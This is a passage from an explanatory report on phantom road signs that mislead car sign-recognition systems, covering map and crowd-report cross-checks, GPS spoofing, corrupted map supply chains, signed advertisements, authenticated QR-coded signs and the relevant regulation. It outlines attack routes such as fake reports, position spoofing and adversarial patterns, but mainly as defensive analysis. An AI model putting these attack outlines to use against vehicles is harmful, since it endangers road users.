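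Cars now normally combine camera readings with map data. The Commission calls a camera with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the state of the art, and Euro NCAP reports that the BMW i5 uses map limits and live camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. Yet Autocar reported that the i5 was among the cars that displayed illegal speed limits in Thatcham Research's test. An accurate British map should contain no such limits, so the map evidently didn't prevent every impossible reading.

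Scoring schemes allow many errors. A November 2024 draft of Euro NCAP's protocol gave its accuracy points to cars that were right for more than 80 per cent of the distance and at more than 80 per cent of the changes.

Published figures rarely separate false signs from missed ones. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) gives both for a camera-only prototype, which reported less than one false sign in 150 minutes and missed about 10 per cent of genuine signs. The result is so old that it is weak evidence about current cars. The prototype's developers planned to add map data mainly to supply speed limits when another vehicle hid a sign, and they expected the camera to supply temporary limits missing from the map. A system designed to fill gaps in this way would not necessarily reject an extra sign.

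### Reports from other cars

Nassi and colleagues suggested in 2019 that drivers could build a shared database of signs through a navigation app such as Waze, and made a similar proposal in the printing-house paper. Shared reports could be newer than a stored map. The European approval rules already allow a car to learn about temporary limits from other vehicles in real time, without detecting the sign itself.

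Such reports should work well against brief phantoms, provided that cars also report when they pass a place without detecting a sign. In the earlier billboard example, only about one passing car in 24 could read a half-second phantom in a one-minute loop. If each car detects genuine signs 90 per cent of the time and the cars' errors are independent, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least six of the last ten cars would report a genuine sign, and almost no chance that as many would report the phantom.

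That assumption fails for a printed billboard. If the picture fools one car, it will probably fool others with the same recogniser, and their honest reports will confirm the phantom sign. Reports of the sign on the bus should be easy to discard because they would be scattered along its route, but they could build up at bus stops, particularly if many buses carry the same advertisement. The first cars to reach new roadworks would have no reports to consult.

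Attackers can also submit false reports. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the database depends on input from other drivers and is therefore open to attack. Someone with enough fake accounts could confirm a phantom sign or get a genuine one rejected. If cars accepted new limits from reports alone, the attacker wouldn't need a picture. A carmaker could accept reports only from its own cars, but those cars are more likely to share a recogniser and make the same mistakes.

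### False positions and corrupted maps

Both maps and shared reports depend on the car having an accurate position. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. Nassi and colleagues cite a test by the company Regulus in which this made Tesla's Autopilot navigate in the wrong direction. In principle, an attacker could shift a car's apparent position until a phantom 30 sign matched the record of a genuine one in another street. They would need a transmitter within range of the car, so the attack would no longer be remote. The car could also detect a sudden jump in position by comparing the satellite data with its wheel speed and steering.

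A corrupted map fits the supply-chain attack much better because a map, like an advertisement, passes through several organisations before it reaches the road. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that authorities in the EU make speed limit data available through national access points. Traffic information companies must use the data if it meets a minimum quality standard. Someone who altered a limit at the authority or the map company could send it to every car that uses the map. Checks on pictures and surfaces would be useless because there would be no picture to examine.

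There seems to be no public record of anyone attacking production cars this way, but ordinary map errors are well documented and show that wrong map data can reach the display. Machiani also stresses in *Intelligent Speed Assist Technology Safety Implementation* that accurate speed assistance depends on up-to-date databases.

A car that gives its camera priority over its map can correct a false speed limit in the map when it passes a genuine sign, but not on a stretch without signs. An attacker who controlled both the map and a billboard could make them show the same false limit, though that would take two break-ins. The two could also match by accident if a map company collected limits with cameras on vehicles and recorded a phantom sign on a billboard as a real one.

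The Commission requires carmakers to make the map's version easy to check. This shows whether the car has the latest map, but that map may be corrupted. The map company could provide a better safeguard by comparing each update with the previous version and with what cars detect on the road. If hundreds of cars detect a speed limit of 50 where a new map has 30, someone should check the record before the update goes out.

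### Which rules stop which phantoms

The table applies the rules to a false 30 km/h sign on a street with a 50 km/h limit, assuming an accurate map and honest reports. On a motorway, the plausible-change rule would flag the sign in every column.

| Rule | Print on a moving bus | Print on a parked bus | Print on a billboard | Screen, under half a second | Screen, several seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
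| Minimum time in view | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Fixed position | Rejects | Accepts, unless the car saw it move | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Existing value | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Plausible change | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agreement with a map | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Reports from other cars | Flags | May confirm at regular stops | Probably confirms | Flags | Depends on how often it appears |

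## Protecting the artwork and authenticating the sign

The checks inside the car deal with a phantom sign already beside the road. An earlier check could reveal that an advertisement is not the one the client approved, and a road sign could carry proof that it comes from the road authority. Both methods can use a digital signature, a short string of data calculated from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if even one pixel of the file has changed. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless.

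### Signing the approved advertisement

If the lottery company had digitally signed its advertisement when it approved the proof, the printing house could have verified the signature just before starting the press. Verification would have failed if an attacker had changed the 35 to a 30 in between.

The player in a digital billboard should verify each file's signature before showing it, because an attacker who controls the content software can replace an advertisement after the operator has reviewed it. The secret signing key must not be on the content server, or the attacker could sign the altered file too.

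Printers and operators often have good reasons to change an approved file, such as converting the colours for a press or resizing a video for different screens. Each change invalidates the signature. The client could sign every final version, which means more rounds of approval, or the printer could sign again after making its changes. Letting the printer sign is more convenient, but an intruder in the printing house could alter the picture just before the printer signs it.

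If an intruder in the printing house controls the computer that verifies the artwork's signature, malware can make it report success every time. A separate machine should therefore verify the signature, using a public key that the intruder can't replace. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) describes a scheme for two parties to sign a document, designed to expose any later change and to stop anyone moving a valid signature to another document, but it explicitly excludes malware that fully controls the signing device.

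A signature can't help if the attacker alters the file before the client approves it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, lists the same problem for car software, where someone manipulates the software before an intact update process delivers it. A signature also wouldn't have stopped the 50 in the lottery advertisement, because the phantom was accidental and the company would have signed the file willingly.

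### Checking the output and searching for signs

The printer can also compare the first finished print with the approved proof. This catches changes made after verification, for instance by malware in the press's software.

For a screen, the equivalent is to record what the player sends to the display and compare it with the approved video. Software would have to compare every frame, because occasional snapshots can miss a brief phantom. If a phantom appears for half a second in a one-minute loop, a random snapshot has one chance in 120 of catching it, and 100 random snapshots would still miss it 43 per cent of the time.

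Neither comparison detects a phantom that is already in the approved version. The client or printer could check for one before release by running several sign detectors on the artwork at the sizes and angles a passing car would see. This could catch the accidental 50 as well as a deliberate stop sign.

Screening artwork is much easier than screening images in a car, because a false alarm only means that someone has to look at an advertisement. If the detectors flagged 2 per cent of ordinary advertisements, a company that produced 1,000 a year would have to look at 20 of them. It could therefore set a very sensitive threshold, and it could also use large models that are too slow for driving.

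Adversarial patterns are harder to screen for, but one that transfers well enough to threaten many cars will probably trigger some of the screening detectors too. The DiffSign stop sign, made with one public detector, also fooled six others in most frames. A pattern tuned to a single carmaker's secret model might not trigger any of the screening detectors. Carmakers could offer their own recognisers as a screening service, but they would have to restrict access because attackers could use it to test their phantoms.

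| Check | Altered before approval | Altered after approval | Altered after verification | Phantom by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Output compared with proof | Misses | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Detectors run on the approved file | May catch | Misses | Misses | May catch |
| Detectors run on the output | May catch | May catch | May catch | May catch |

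The best arrangement would be to screen the artwork, have a person approve it, sign it, and then compare the output with it. It is unclear how many printing houses and billboard operators do any of this beyond ordinary proofing. In their printing-house paper, Nassi and colleagues suggest only countermeasures that concern the car or the road sign.

### How a car would verify a road sign

In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues say the most effective way to stop false signs from misleading the Mobileye device is to put a QR code on each genuine sign. The code would contain the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. The code needs no power, and an attacker who prints an advertisement can't produce a valid signature for a new message.

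Verification would work roughly like this:

1. The road authority writes the message, signs it with its secret key and puts the code on the sign.
2. The car's camera finds the sign and reads the code.
3. The car verifies the signature with the authority's public key, which it has stored in advance.
4. It checks that the type in the message matches the sign in the picture.
5. It checks that the coordinates match its own position.

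The fourth step also helps against stickers that make a recogniser misread a genuine sign, because the message would still contain the correct sign type. The fifth step is needed because anyone can photograph a valid code and print it elsewhere.

A copied code passes the first four steps, so the defence depends on how precisely the car can check the location. If the car accepts signs within 20 metres of the stated position, a code copied from a side street could pass on a billboard at the junction and impose the side street's limit on the main road. Adding the direction of travel to the message would fix this case. The message also needs an expiry date, or the authority needs a way to cancel it. Otherwise an old 30 sign remains valid at that spot after the limit has risen to 50.

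A code copied onto a bus would match its coordinates only for the few seconds when the bus passed the original sign. The speed limit it gave the car would usually apply there anyway.

Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that false satellite signals could make the car mistake one location for another. Authenticating satellite signals doesn't fully solve the problem. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) examines attacks that relay authenticated signals to a receiver to give it a false position. These attacks still need a transmitter near the car.

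### Dirt and distance

A camera has to see every small square of a QR code, so a code needs more detail than the sign around it. *Secure Location-Aware Authentication and Communication for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2020), which uses QR codes to pass public keys between vehicles, gives a formula for the size. In simpler notation, it is

Code width = W / N × M × P

where W is the width of the scene at that distance, N the number of camera pixels across it, M the number of squares across the code including its margin, and P the number of pixels needed per square. In theory one pixel per square is enough.

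The code in that study is 33 squares across. At 30 metres, each pixel of a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels covers 1.5 cm. To be read from that distance, the code would have to be about 50 cm wide at one pixel per square, or a metre wide at a more realistic two. A QR code of that type also holds at most 32 bytes, and a common kind of signature takes 64. A code with room for the signature, a short message and the strongest error correction is 57 squares across. If it covered the whole of a 60 cm sign, the camera could read it from about 10 metres at two pixels per square.

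That might be early enough for a speed limit sign but would be too late for a stop sign, as with the shuttle's lidar, so the car would have to start braking and verify the sign while braking. Motion also blurs the code, and a code that covered the whole sign would make it unreadable to drivers.

One solution is to print the code so that it shows only in infrared, where it can share the surface with the ordinary picture. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) studies codes of this kind. The car would need a camera sensitive to infrared, since normal car cameras filter most of it out.

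Both kinds of code can tolerate some dirt, because they contain more data than the message strictly needs. QR codes can correct errors in up to 30 per cent of the data. Sayin and colleagues give the general limits for block codes. Let d be the smallest number of places in which any two valid codes differ. If a code turns k symbols of message into n symbols on the sign, then

d ≤ n − k + 1

and the reader can correct (d − 1) / 2 wrong symbols, rounded down. With 10 symbols of message and 30 on the sign, d can be 21, so the car could still read the sign with any 10 symbols obscured by leaves, graffiti or snow.

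An attacker who changes more than 10 symbols might turn the code into a different valid one. People can't see or interpret the code, so they wouldn't notice, and the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Sayin and colleagues designed a detector that raises an alarm with a probability that depends on how many errors it corrected. They chose the probabilities to balance missed attacks against false alarms, treating the problem as a game in which the attacker knows the rule.

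Error correction alone doesn't show who made the code. An attacker who knows the format could print an error-free code for another sign. With a digital signature, an altered message would fail verification, so damaging the code could only make it unreadable. That is still a problem if the car ignores signs it can't verify, because mud covering the code would then make it ignore a stop sign.

### Lost keys and radio messages

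If someone steals the authority's secret key, they can sign any message for any place, and cars will accept it. The authority must then revoke the key in every car and replace the code on every sign that used it. Separate keys for each region would limit the damage. Signs stand for many years, which gives attackers time to break a weak key. UN Regulation 155 lists short keys with long periods of validity as a weakness.

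A roadside transmitter could send the same information by radio. Dirt wouldn't matter, the message could arrive well before the sign came into view, and the authority could change the key without visiting every sign. Regulation 155 already requires a car to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. Each message would have to state its time and place, so that a car could reject a copy replayed later or somewhere else.

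Nassi and colleagues warn that attackers could take over or imitate transmitters, or jam their signals. A digital signature prevents imitation, but not takeover or jamming. If jamming makes the car fall back on its camera, a phantom sign works again, though the attacker needs jamming equipment nearby.

Researchers are also preparing for quantum computers, which could break the signatures in common use. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether replacements are practical for radio messages to and from vehicles, and *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) proposes a more efficient method. The size of these signatures is a bigger problem for printed codes than for radio messages. A signature under ML-DSA, a US standard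 designed to resist quantum computers, takes at least 2,420 bytes, which only just fits into the largest QR code. The camera in the example above could read such a code on a 60 cm sign from only about 3 metres away.

### While most signs have no code

In the printing-house paper, Nassi and colleagues propose that cars ignore any sign without a code. This would stop every phantom without a valid code, including accidental ones, but it can't work until almost all genuine signs carry codes. Suppose a car meets one phantom for every 10,000 genuine signs. If 90 per cent of the genuine signs carry a code, the car ignores 1,000 genuine signs for each phantom it rejects. At 99 per cent, it still ignores 100. The car would also fail the European approval test.

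*MobilBye* describes its countermeasures as possible within a short time. That seems optimistic for the QR code, since road authorities would have to agree on a format, manage the keys and add codes to all their signs. Portable roadworks signs would be particularly awkward, because each job would need a code with new coordinates. Either the authority would have to issue every code, or contractors would have to hold keys, which would give thieves more places to steal one.

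A code would still be useful during the transition if the car treated it as extra evidence. A 30 limit sign with a valid code at new roadworks could take effect at once, even though no map contains it, while one without a code would wait for the driver's confirmation. The car's other checks could then be stricter, because fewer genuine signs would depend on them. An authority could also put codes on every sign along one motorway and publish a digitally signed list of such roads. A missing code would be good evidence of a phantom sign only on those roads.

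Coded signs for live driving still seem to be at the proposal stage. Even keeping an inventory of signs, a simpler job, leaves technical questions open. *RF-Enhanced Road Infrastructure for Intelligent Transportation* (2023) proposes radio tags that store each sign's traffic rule, but still had to establish how distance and mounting height affect the reading. Roadside radio is further along, at least in regulation. Regulation 155 includes infrastructure messages among those a car may receive, though this doesn't show how many roads have transmitters or how many transmitters send signed speed limits.

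### Duties of display makers and operators

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. A billboard's player, its content software and a connected printing press all seem to qualify. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a full notification within 72. The rule addresses cases like the attacks on MagicINFO, Samsung's signage software.

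The remaining duties, including security assessments for new products, start on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that these duties generally cover a product already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it later, although the reporting duty applies regardless of the product's age. An operator could therefore keep using an old display for years.

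The Act also excludes cloud services designed and developed by anyone other than the product's manufacturer. A firm that only distributes advertisements to other companies' screens might fall outside it, although a separate EU directive covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers. Buyers may set stricter requirements than the Act's, so a billboard operator could insist on players that verify signed artwork.

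None of this regulates the picture itself, so an authorised user could upload a lottery advertisement that cars misread, and the display would show it as designed.

### Duties of printers and advertisers

The main international rule on advertisements that resemble road signs is much older than sign-reading cameras. Article 4 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), agreed in Vienna, commits governments to prohibit any board, notice, marking or device that "might be confused with signs". The convention came into force in June 1978 and has 75 parties, according to its United Nations status page.

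This wording seems to cover a realistic stop sign on a billboard, whether it got there by accident or through an attack. The article doesn't specify who might be confused, so a lawyer could argue that a car's camera counts. But the same sentence also mentions dazzling road users and distracting them, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind. No driver would mistake a lottery number for a speed limit, and only about one person in five saw the intended sign in a DiffSign pattern. It is also debatable whether printing an advertisement on a bus counts as installing a board or notice.

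The convention binds governments, so the duties of a particular advertiser or printer depend on national law. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover paper posters, because they have no digital elements. It also doesn't require a printing house that buys a secure press to search its customers' artwork for road signs.

The convention also tells governments to prohibit attaching anything unrelated to the sign's purpose to a road sign. An authentication code should count as related, and another article lets governments depart from the rules temporarily for experiments on certain sections of road.

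### Duties of carmakers

Carmakers have the most extensive duties. UN Regulation 155 requires them to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, and monitor for attacks after the cars are on the road. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

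Its list of threats includes false messages, untrusted sources and compromised parts. A backdoor in a supplier's sign recogniser fits the last quite well, but the list doesn't mention road signs or deceptive images. The nearest example is someone using a magnet to disturb a sensor on the gearbox, and the prescribed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That would be useless against a picture, since the attacker never accesses the car.

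The duty to verify messages doesn't cover road signs either. If a sign counted as a message, no car could comply, because ordinary signs carry nothing to verify. Elsewhere, the regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. This is close to checking a sign against lidar or a map, but the regulation lists it under attempts to get round monitoring systems.

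Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't ignore threats that the list leaves out. Published attacks on production cars make it hard to argue that phantom signs are irrelevant. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a carmaker might claim that a printed picture is not a cyber threat. Adding phantom signs to the list as an explicit example would settle the question.

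Amendments have not moved in that direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a unanimous vote for clearer examples of spoofing, but the spoofing examples in the current text concern messages. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April 2026 that deals with messages, code and unauthorised access.

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that carmakers widely use to meet Regulation 155, sets out a process for finding and treating security risks. A team following it could include phantom signs in its analysis, but the standard doesn't prescribe a specific defence. Accidental phantoms fit better under ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 and an early version of ISO 21448 as examples of what approval authorities' staff should know.

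American guidance comes closest to describing the problem. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, says manufacturers should consider risks including "road sign modification" and the "excitation of machine learning false positives", as quoted in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*. The first phrase describes tampering with a real sign, while the second fits an advertisement that a car mistakes for a stop sign, with or without an attacker. But the guidance is not binding, as Hunton's *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices* points out.
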